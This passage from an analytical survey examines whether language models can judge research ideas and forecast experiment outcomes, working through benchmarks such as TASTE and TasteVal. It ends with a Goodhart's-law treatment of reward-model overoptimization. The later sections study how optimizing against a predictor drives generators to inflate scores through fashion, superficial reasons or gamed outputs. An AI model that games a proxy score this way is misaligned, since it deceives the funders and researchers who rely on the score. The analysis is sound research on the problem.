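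Larger collections of ratings give less encouraging results. *Ideation Arena* (2026) gathered more than 6,000 votes from 105 active researchers, who compared proposals without knowing which system had written them. LLM judges could not reliably reproduce the votes on any of five criteria. They did worst on feasibility, where only three judges matched the researchers' votes more than 60% of the time.

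Models trained on scientists' ratings may still predict new ratings poorly. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained reward models on pairs of AI-generated hypotheses in which a scientist had rated one above the other. The prompts included the scientist's own ideas to indicate their views. Accuracy on new pairs levelled off at about 60%, and a model with 32 billion parameters did no better than one with 14 billion. The main limit may be noise in the ratings, but a lack of useful information in the hypotheses would produce the same result.

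*TIGER* learns from disagreement between raters by training a separate reward model for each one. It uses scores from two PhD researchers and three LLMs on ideas for 400 research requests. Separate models make sense for an assistant that serves one scientist, but a funder would still have to decide whose taste to use.

### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of AI safety research proposals, is the most careful attempt to obtain reliable expert labels. Safety research often concerns systems that don't exist yet, so there may be no measured outcome to use as a label. TASTE therefore tests whether a model prefers the same proposals as experienced researchers.

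Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The two pairs never spoke to each other, so one pair's scores could be checked against the other's.

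At first, researchers' preferences agreed with those of the other pair only 53% of the time, close to chance. After discussion, agreement across all the revised scores was 49%. But when Baig and colleagues kept only the revised scores in which a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. They then required a difference of at least two points between the proposals and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate human agreement at 77%.

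That estimate compares scores that may come from two people who each read only one of the proposals. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement. The filters were designed to select pairs with a clear winner, as Tong and colleagues' filters were for ICLR papers, so neither figure measures how well researchers agree about proposals in general.

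Even on these pairs, models did poorly. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers 60% of the time, and almost every other model was within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 scored only 48% when set to reason briefly, so longer reasoning seems to have helped it. The margin of error for each model is about ten points either way, so their ranking is unreliable, but the gap between the models and the researchers is less likely to be due to chance.

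The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The models still gave this a lot of weight when both proposals answered the same question, which explains part of the gap. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question, which is much worse than guessing. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

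This weakness may be easy to fix, but TASTE has other limits. The correct answer for each pair is one researcher's opinion. A single model wrote all the proposals, so they may vary less than human proposals do. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing. A model that scored 100% would have learned these researchers' preferences, which may not lead to good research.

### Presentation and repeated mistakes

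Automated reviewers respond to features unrelated to the merit of the work. In TASTE, the probability that some models gave for one proposal being better than another changed by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two was swapped. In *Ideation Arena*, judges comparing proposals of similar strength chose the longer one in 50.9% to 62.0% of clear decisions, depending on the judge and the criterion. Some judges also favour text from their own model family. *IdeaScientist* uses a Qwen model as its main judge partly because the Qwen model showed less of this bias than a stronger Claude model.

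A developer can correct for order by asking every question twice, with the order swapped the second time. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer proposal may contain a better plan. Clear and confident writing is harder still, because good researchers often write well and a predictor that ignored writing style would lose some accuracy.

Human reviewers are affected by irrelevant things too. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found that reviews submitted after the deadline were shorter and gave higher scores. But they also argue that when mistakes are inevitable, variation between reviewers can prevent one kind of paper from being rejected every time. They found that at least 427 of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 were later published elsewhere. If every conference used the same predictor, a paper that it underrated would get the same low score at all of them. Authors would also have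 a strong reason to learn what raises the predictor's scores, because the same tactics would work at every conference.

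## Can models tell which experiments will work before they are run?

Machine-learning experiments supply a label that depends less on opinion than citations or review scores do, because a test measures the result of running a program. The measurement often arrives within hours or days, so developers can collect thousands of outcomes and check a forecast soon after making it.

### Which of two published ideas scored higher?

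In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected benchmark results from conference papers. Each of their examples gives a research goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and describes two methods for reaching it. The predictor must pick the method that did better on more of the benchmarks. Both sets of results come from the same paper, because two papers may have used different data or settings. An LLM wrote the descriptions, leaving out any results, and students checked the test examples against the original papers.

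Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of these pairs and tested it on 1,585 others. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's original training data ends. A separate program looked up earlier papers that might help. With these papers, the model scored 51.9% before training on the pairs and 77.0% after.

They describe the untrained score as no better than random guessing. But, like Tong and colleagues, they count a pair as correct only if the model gives the right answer in both orders, so guessing would score only 25%. The calculation used earlier for Scientific Judge puts the untrained model's ordinary pairwise accuracy between 51.9% and 76%, and the trained model's between 77% and 88.5%. These ranges don't overlap, so training did improve the model's judgement, but the gain could be much smaller than the 25 points between the two scores.

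Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs in natural language processing. Five people with a background in the topic considered each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%).

The researchers seem to have been mostly guessing. Each one agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but their own votes counted towards that majority, and five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. Wen and colleagues also report a "ceiling" of 60.0%, which they get by keeping only the best researcher on each topic. If five people guessed independently on nine pairs, the best of them would average about 69%. The comparison shows that experts can't do this task in nine minutes, but not how they would do with a few days to read the literature. With only 45 pairs,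 the system's score also has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

A much smaller model can learn a similar task. For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected outcomes from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods on each benchmark, shortly before it closed. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas, comparing each pair on a single benchmark, and left out near-ties. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1%, again counting only answers that were right in both orders. GPT-5, without training on the pairs, scored 61.1%.

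Mule and colleagues' test separates past from future less strictly than Wen and colleagues' does. They split the ideas on each leaderboard at random within each period, so the model trains on methods from the same years, and often the same leaderboards, as the test methods. It can learn, for example, which families of methods did well on a benchmark in 2021 and apply that to other methods from 2021, which nobody making a forecast at the time could have done.

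Mule and colleagues also trained versions of the model to explain their choices, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Two of these versions reached 71.4%, but accuracy was a poor indicator of how good the explanations were. One of the two often gave superficial reasons, such as calling a method "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Another version, which scored 72.7%, stopped giving reasons partway through training. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences before answering.

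### Unpublished ideas and unfamiliar fields

Published papers are a biased sample of research ideas, because authors seldom publish a method that loses to existing ones. A research agent has to judge ideas that haven't been selected this way. Wen and colleagues tested their system on such ideas, using 35 unpublished projects from Si and colleagues' research on LLM and human ideas. The system had to predict whether each idea beat its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on.

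Removing ties left 33 pairs, and the system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The score should also be compared with how often the new ideas won, because if most of them lost, always picking the baseline would beat 50%. The result is encouraging, but 33 pairs are too few to support Wen and colleagues' suggestion of using the system as a reward model.

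Mule and colleagues tested their models on 705 pairs from benchmarks in unfamiliar fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. The main trained versions scored between 45.7% and 49.1%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But GPT-5 scored 46.0%, so nearly all of the advantage from training had gone. This test is harder because it includes near-ties, which explains some of the fall from 77.1%. GPT-5 fell by 15 points between the two tests, and the version trained only to give an answer fell by 31.

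The skill carried over better to Wen and colleagues' test set, where the best small model scored 67.5%. Mule and colleagues compare this with the 51.4% they cite for GPT-4.1 without training on the pairs. The trained GPT-4.1 system is the more relevant comparison, and it scored about ten points higher than their model.

Both groups checked whether their predictors relied on superficial cues. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, which made little difference. They also tested 289 features that an LLM suggested the predictor might favour. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the winning idea showed the feature more strongly and 68.5% on the others. The gap was wider when the feature was being tailored to a specific problem, at 80.6% against 62.0%. The predictor therefore favours certain kinds of idea, but it still picks the winner more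 often than not when the losing idea is the kind it favours. Most of Mule and colleagues' trained models favoured newer methods on the easiest pairs.

### How large will the change be?

Bansal and colleagues asked models to predict the score each idea would produce, because a choice between two ideas doesn't show whether the better one is worth the computing time. For each of eight data-science competitions, they started with a program that would have placed near the middle of the rankings. Three LLMs each proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs. This gave 12 ideas per LLM per competition, or 288 in all, of which 269 produced usable results.

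For half of the ideas, the prompt asked for a change that looked reasonable but would lower the score. This spread the outcomes in both directions. Five LLMs then forecast the result of every change:

| Forecaster | R² | Slope | Right direction | Expected share of the best gain (√R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 64% |
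| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 36% |

Always forecasting a fall would have given the right direction at most about 57% of the time, so even the weakest forecaster knew something.

The last column uses the bell-curve formula from the first section. For Opus 5.5, √0.49 is 0.7. In a pool of 16 ideas, the best outcome averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The idea with Opus 5.5's highest forecast would average 0.7 × 1.77, or 1.24, while a random pick would average zero. By running only the experiment with the highest forecast, the agent would get, on average, 70% of the gain from running all 16 and keeping the best.

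An agent should probably expect less than this. Most of the measured changes were close to zero and a few were very large, so they did not follow a bell curve. The pool was also unusually easy to sort because half of the ideas were meant to fail, whereas an agent would only propose ideas it hoped would succeed. If the outcomes of the agent's ideas had half the variance and the forecasting errors stayed the same size, R² would be 0.245/(0.245 + 0.51), or about 0.32, and the expected share of the best gain would fall from 70% to 57%.

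Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes of forecast against measured change that every model underestimates large changes. When the score rose by two standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 had typically forecast a rise of about 1.2. But an agent choosing an experiment knows only the forecast, so it needs the slope of measured change against forecast. That slope is R² divided by the published slope, which for Opus 5.5 is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80. Each extra standard deviation in the forecast went with only 0.8 of a standard deviation in the measured change, so an agent should shrink these forecasts by about a fifth, not enlarge them.

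Both statements can be true because a forecaster with incomplete information should predict less extreme changes than the ones that occur. If Opus 5.5's forecasts were the right size on average, its published slope would equal its R² of 0.49. The slope was 0.61, so its forecasts were somewhat too extreme.

Accuracy varied greatly between competitions. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. In one dog-breed experiment, which increased the penalty on large classifier weights tenfold, Opus 5.5 forecast that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. The figures for each competition are rough because they rest on only about 34 ideas, but an agent facing a new task still can't assume that the overall accuracy will apply.

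More reasoning improved the three strongest models' predictions. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. The models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas, unlike some of the automated reviewers described in the previous section. The choice of LLM to write the code also made little difference. When two LLMs each implemented the same 66 ideas, their results differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation for 58 of the ideas. All of these findings come from programs that had to finish within 15 minutes, and the results of training a large language model may be harder to predict.

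### Learning from earlier experiments

Researchers who have worked with one system for months know what has already failed on it. Wang and colleagues measured how much an LLM gains from that kind of experience. They set up nine research environments, each with a fixed starting system, computing budget and test. Six involve training small language models from scratch, two involve further training in mathematics or coding, and one involves making a finished model run faster.

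Their predictor is Claude Opus 5, with no extra training. It reads a description of the environment and a proposed change, then forecasts the gain. In one condition, its prompt also contains the records of earlier experiments, including what each changed and how the score moved. Wang and colleagues compare it with a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar past changes and predicts the median of their gains. The table gives rank correlations for new changes in five environments, with records from the same environment:

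| Environment | Records | Opus 5 without records | Nearest neighbour | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Further training in mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Further training in coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Running a finished model faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

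With the records, Opus 5's average rank correlation rose from 0.506 to 0.774. The nearest-neighbour method reaches 0.78 in the first environment, so many of the new changes must resemble old ones, and some of the benefit probably comes from recognising them. But Opus 5 with records beats that method in every environment, so it is doing more than looking up the closest match.

In the first environment, records made more difference than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues tested 13 LLMs, and the worst model with records scored slightly higher (0.64) than the best model without them (0.62). Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest only increased its score from 0.61 to 0.65.

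Records from other environments helped less. Wang and colleagues had Opus 5 make predictions for each of five environments that train small language models, using records only from the other four. The mean rank correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729, although in two of the five the improvement could be due to chance. The nearest-neighbour method reached 0.36.

The nearest-neighbour method was wrong, for example, about a proposal to use a variant of Muon in an environment called Nanochat. Muon is an optimizer, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so the method forecast a gain of 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text). But Nanochat's starting recipe already used Muon, so that gain was not available, and the result was 0.036 worse. Opus 5, without any records, forecast that it would be 0.035 worse.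 A record of a successful change is useful only if the predictor takes account of what the change replaced.

Experience may transfer even less well between different kinds of training. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests methods for forecasting how a training run will turn out. Its skill score gives zero to a forecast that repeats the last measured value. A model trained on past runs scored 0.675 on pretraining and fine-tuning but −0.311 on reinforcement learning, which is worse than assuming that nothing would change.

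Wang and colleagues also measured regret, the gain lost by missing the best candidate, to test whether better forecasts lead to better choices. Records from the same environment cut regret by an average of 58%, and records from other environments cut it by 52%.

These percentages can make small differences look large. In the environment based on Qwen3, records from elsewhere cut regret by 78%, from 0.00094 to 0.00021 bits per byte. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the unchanged starting recipe with different random seeds, the results had a standard deviation of 0.00507, about seven times that reduction. The benefit was much clearer in the coding environment, where regret was 4.16 percentage points for random choice, 2.20 for Opus 5 alone and 0.83 with records. The 34 records behind that improvement would have taken about 13,800 hours of processor time at the environment's average rate,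 so the method is more practical for a laboratory that has already run the experiments than for one that would have to run them first.

Methods that ranked experiments more accurately didn't always choose better ones. In the environment where the task was to make a model run faster, the nearest-neighbour method had less regret than Opus 5 with records, even though its rank correlation was much lower.

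Forecasts for 16 candidates cost about $6.30 in total, compared with about $127 for a typical experiment. Wang and colleagues also simulated eight rounds of research, with 24 experiments in total, using outcomes they had already measured. Starting with records from the same environment raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and starting with records from other environments raised it by 11.6%. They recommend keeping records of failures as well as successes.

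### Forecasting in the middle of a project

Researchers seldom choose experiments from a fixed list, because each result changes what is worth trying next. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to test models on this process. The model being tested, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher gets no advantage from being a better programmer.

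TasteVal has eight unpublished tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 processor. The Researcher can see its score on a validation set, but a hidden test set determines the final result. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts act as Researchers with the same Coder and budget. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

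The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is 2 if the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20. Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its lead in the final results was smaller. It improved on a weak starting solution 1.14 times as much as the best expert did, so it mostly reached similar results sooner. Its multiplier also depends on having a clear score to aim at, since hiding the metric roughly halved the multipliers of two other Claude models.

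The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. The model rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasting separately, using 1,173 experiments from 120 of these attempts. The model reads the task, the planned experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same attempt with their scores, then predicts the planned experiment's validation score. The test is not strictly prospective because the outcomes already existed, but the tasks had never been public, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers.

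Jaffe and Sherburn divide each forecast's error by the average amount the score had changed from one experiment to the next. If that average was 0.02, a forecast that is wrong by 0.01 has a scaled error of 0.5. Using the last score as the forecast gives an average scaled error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gives 0.561. No forecaster could get to zero, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. They ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that this noise alone produces a scaled error of at least 0.211.

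The best models have an error of about 0.41, which closes about half of the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the estimated noise floor of 0.211. Measured from the stronger of the two simple forecasts, they close about 43% of the gap. The true floor is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder might implement the same description. If so, the models are closer to the limit than these percentages suggest.

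Forecasting error has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year, while the compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This suggests that much of the recent progress at running experiments came from something other than better forecasts of the score, such as thinking of better experiments.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

These results look similar when expressed as pairwise accuracy. The bell-curve formula used earlier for peer review converts Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 in Bansal and colleagues' test to about 75%, and Wang and colleagues' rank correlation of 0.774 to about 79%. Wen and colleagues and Mule and colleagues both report 77%. This similarity doesn't establish that predictors are right about three times in four on every task.

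The agreement is mostly a coincidence. The two 77% figures come from tests that require the right answer in both orders, so ordinary accuracy would be higher. Mule and colleagues removed near-ties from their main test, while Bansal and colleagues kept many changes that hardly moved the score and added ideas that were meant to fail. The predictors also received different information: prose summaries for Wen and colleagues' system, the exact lines of code for Bansal and colleagues' forecasters, and up to hundreds of results from the same environment for Wang and colleagues' predictor.

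A very accurate forecast of a raw score may be little help in choosing experiments. *MLE-World* (2026), which trains a model to predict what happens when a machine-learning program runs, finds that statistics about the task already predict many validation scores. If programs for one competition usually score about 0.9 and programs for another about 0.6, a predictor can do well across both without predicting which changes would raise scores in either. Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the change instead of the final result, and Jaffe and Sherburn avoid it by scaling errors to how much scores move within each attempt.

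A fair ranking would require every predictor to have the same candidates and the same information. Mule and colleagues came closest by using Wen and colleagues' test set, but the larger system could look up papers and the small models couldn't.

### A good score and a good question

In all five studies of choosing experiments, people chose the question before the predictor was applied. Wen and colleagues supply the benchmarks, Bansal and colleagues supply the competition, and Wang and colleagues define the gain. A predictor can therefore be excellent at forecasting which change will raise a score but unable to judge whether the score is worth raising. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking problems worth solving as part of research taste, but say that TasteVal doesn't measure it.

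Predicted gain is an incomplete guide even when the question is a good one. Wang and colleagues ask for the median gain. Suppose one idea has a 30% chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise changes nothing, while another is certain to gain half a point. Ranking by median favors the second idea because the first has a median gain of zero, even though its average gain is 3 points. An agent that can run many experiments and keep the best result should usually prefer the riskier first idea.

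An experiment can also be worth running because its result is uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can predict a result can skip the experiment and save the computing time for uncertain ones. An agent that always runs the idea with the highest forecast may instead use its budget on successes it could already predict. It might learn more from a surprising failure, but its predictor would score that experiment as a loss.

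When Wen and colleagues collected papers to train their predictor, they filtered out those that weren't about empirical results, including work on "rethinking" or "understanding" a topic. This was sensible for their purpose, because such papers often have no winning method to record. But as a result, the training data contained no examples of research that was valuable because it showed that people had been asking the wrong question.

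## Why does a useful predictor become less reliable when it is the objective?

Accuracy tests usually use candidates that were not chosen for their predicted scores, so a predictor that does well on them may be less accurate when its score is the objective.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms by which optimizing a measure weakens its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. An invented model shows how they differ. Suppose that a predictor's score for an idea is

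score = merit + fashion

Merit is an idea's research value, and fashion is everything else that raises its score, such as a popular topic. Across the candidates, merit and fashion each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They are independent, so fashionable ideas are as good as others on average.

### Choosing from a fixed list

The score's correlation with merit is 1/√2, or 0.71. By the formula used earlier for peer review, the predictor puts 75% of random pairs in the right order of merit. The table shows what happens when a funder picks the candidate with the highest score from lists of different lengths.

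| Candidates | Winner's average score | Merit in that score | Fashion in that score | Merit of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 2.46 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The score has variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.55 points. Merit and fashion have equal variance, so each contributes half of those points on average.

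Selection has helped, because a randomly chosen candidate would have a merit of 0 on average. But the winner is above average in fashionability by the same amount as in merit. This is regressional Goodhart, in which choosing by a measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. For example, the paper that a citation predictor ranks first probably has both a good result and a popular topic. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

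Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent bell curves:

merit's share of the score = Var(merit) / (Var(merit) + Var(fashion))

If fashion had a variance of 4 instead of 1, merit would supply only a fifth of the winner's score.

With equal variances, an extra point of score brings half a point of merit at every level. But the score is worse at ranking the top candidates. Among the top 1% by score, its correlation with merit is only about 0.30, because these candidates have nearly equal scores but still differ widely in merit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that for bell curves this correlation falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly.

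*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The model gives this some support, because choosing from the list never makes the score misleading about which direction is better.

Whether merit and fashion are independent matters less here than one might expect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows them to be correlated. If merit has variance a, fashion has variance b, and their covariance is c, merit's average share of a high score is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With equal variances, this is one half whatever the covariance. Selection would lower merit only if a + c were negative, in which case the score would correlate negatively with merit across the whole list, and an ordinary accuracy test against merit would reveal that. So if everything follows bell curves, a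 predictor that is useful on random pairs can't become harmful just because someone selects the highest scores.

### Letting a generator change the idea

A funder has to take each candidate's mix of merit and fashion as it is, but a generator can change the two separately. Suppose that raising an idea's merit by m and its fashion by f takes 10m² + f² units of effort. Each further improvement is then harder than the last, and raising merit takes ten times as much effort as raising fashion by the same amount.

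A generator that raises the score with the least effort will add merit and fashion until a little more score takes the same effort from either. The marginal effort is 20m for merit and 2f for fashion, where m and f are the amounts added, so the two are equal when f is ten times m. Fashion therefore makes up 10/11 of the gain, or about 91%. To raise a score by 3.55 points, the generator adds 3.22 points of fashion and only 0.32 of merit, whereas picking the best of 100 existing ideas gave 1.77 of merit for the same score. If the generator had spent the same effort on merit alone, it would have added 1.07 points of merit.

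This is an example of causal Goodhart. The correlation of 0.71 described how scores and merit varied together without interference, and it may not hold when someone deliberately changes one of them. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, which raises their scores on two tests but weakens the relation between those scores. Similarly, if clear writing attracts citations, as Cortes and Lawrence suspected, a laboratory could raise its predicted citations, and perhaps its real ones, by making its abstracts clearer without improving its experiments.

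The 91% depends on the assumed penalties, but there is some basis for making them quadratic. The usual penalty for moving away from the generator's starting point is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a quality of the generator's ideas follows a bell curve of fixed width, moving its average by x adds x²/(2 × variance) to the divergence. The ten-to-one ratio then means the generator's ideas start out with ten times as much variance in fashion as in merit. That seems plausible for a language model, which can switch topics far more easily than it can find a better idea.

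Picking the highest-scoring of many ideas from that generator would also produce a gain that is 91% fashion. If its ideas varied equally in fashion and merit, training would produce the same even split as selection from the funder's list. The danger therefore depends on how easily the score can rise without a rise in merit. Training makes this worse mainly because it can shift the generator's ideas much further than selection can.

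This result depends on how the required effort grows. If it grew linearly, the generator would put all of its effort into fashion, which takes less effort per point. If an idea's fashionableness had an upper limit, the generator could improve the score only through merit after reaching that limit.

The model also assumes that adding fashion does not change merit. If each point of fashion instead removes k points of merit, perhaps because a popular method replaces a more suitable one, the least-effort way to raise the score lowers merit overall when 10k(1 − k) > 1, which happens once k passes about 0.11. A small loss per point is enough because the generator adds much more fashion than merit.

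### New kinds of ideas and people who respond

In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to cases where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it did before. One cause is that the predictor has learned only an approximation of that relationship. For example, published abstracts that claim larger improvements probably belong to better papers on average. But a generator can produce an abstract that claims a larger improvement than any in the training data, and the score may keep rising even when the claim is absurd.

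The relationship between a predictor's score and research value can also change beyond a certain point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that misread wind speeds above the range they were designed for. A benchmark with mistakes in its answer key has the same problem. Better programs get higher scores up to a point, but a program can reach full marks only by reproducing the mistakes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, warns that weak optimization may give no sign of such a breakdown. A predictor could perform well at picking the better of two ideas but fail when picking from a million.

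Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. If a funder announces that a predictor will rank applications, applicants can run the predictor on several drafts and submit the one with the highest score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a story from colonial India in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. An agent may also exploit the funder's selection process to advance a goal it already had. For example, a company that wants scientists to adopt its software could build the software into the kinds of proposal that the predictor rates highly, so that the funder's choices would spread it.

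*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* describes the adversarial category as too broad to be very useful, and it overlaps with the others. For example, an applicant who rewrites a draft changes the score without changing the research, so the case also fits the causal category. The distinction still matters in practice because applicants will look for new weaknesses after the funder has fixed the old ones.

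### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how these effects add up as optimization increases. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled pairs of answers written by a language model. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized answers against the smaller models' scores, and tracked how the gold score changed.

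They tried two kinds of optimization: reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The gain in gold score, R, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

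Here α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how strongly the improvement fades and reverses. Both depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 100 answers gives a gain of 1.18, and choosing from 60,000 gives 1.16. The gain would fall to zero only at about 200 billion answers. Best-of-n moves away from the starting model so slowly that a loss of this size is hard to reach. Under reinforcement learning, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a long training run can easily pass the peak.

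Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal mechanism, because with bell-curve errors the regressional effect alone would slow the gain but not reverse it. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had no measurable benefit over stopping training earlier, though the researchers thought this might depend on their settings.

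In this experiment, the gold model supplied the labels, so the curves show only the damage from predicting those labels imperfectly. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out a further source of overoptimization, the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. This limit matters for research prediction because a generator trained on a perfect citation predictor would show no fall in its gold score but could still fill a field with highly cited, worthless papers.

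Later research found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from a checklist of criteria. On a medical test, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of 600 and then declined modestly, averaging 28.2% over the last 200 steps, while the score given by the training signal rose to 72%. On a science test, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

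The curve can also have other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. It is inaccurate but ranks every answer correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis in which true quality could rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the score's errors relate to the behaviour that optimization favours.

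Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Optimizing beyond about log M brings no further benefit, because the data contain too little information about which answers are best. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square-root formula fitted the peak gains closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels had no noise. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact form of the growth is uncertain, though it is much clearer that the growth is slow.

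If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40% over 600. Scientific Judge learned from nearly 700,000 citation pairs, whereas *Ideation Arena* collected about 6,000 expert votes. If the same rule applied to research ideas, the larger dataset would support only about 24% more gain in its own label. A small set of labels closer to research value could then be the better choice, if it is large enough to train a working predictor.

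### Which has the heavier tail?

Extreme values are very rare in a bell curve but much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. Citations are heavy-tailed, with a few papers collecting a large share of the total. If merit and fashion still each have a variance of 1 but one of them has a heavy tail (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled), the score's correlation with merit is still 0.71. The table shows the average merit of ideas with a given score.

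| Score | Both bell curves | Fashion heavy-tailed | Merit heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 9.6 |

The three cases look the same at a score of 3 but differ at 10. If both qualities follow bell curves, a total of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from 5 and 5 as from 10 and 0. If one quality has a heavy tail, a total of 10 almost always comes from an extreme value in that quality, so the idea is either superb or barely better than average, depending on which quality it is. About one candidate in 4,500 would then score that high, so an agent that generates thousands of ideas would encounter such scores.

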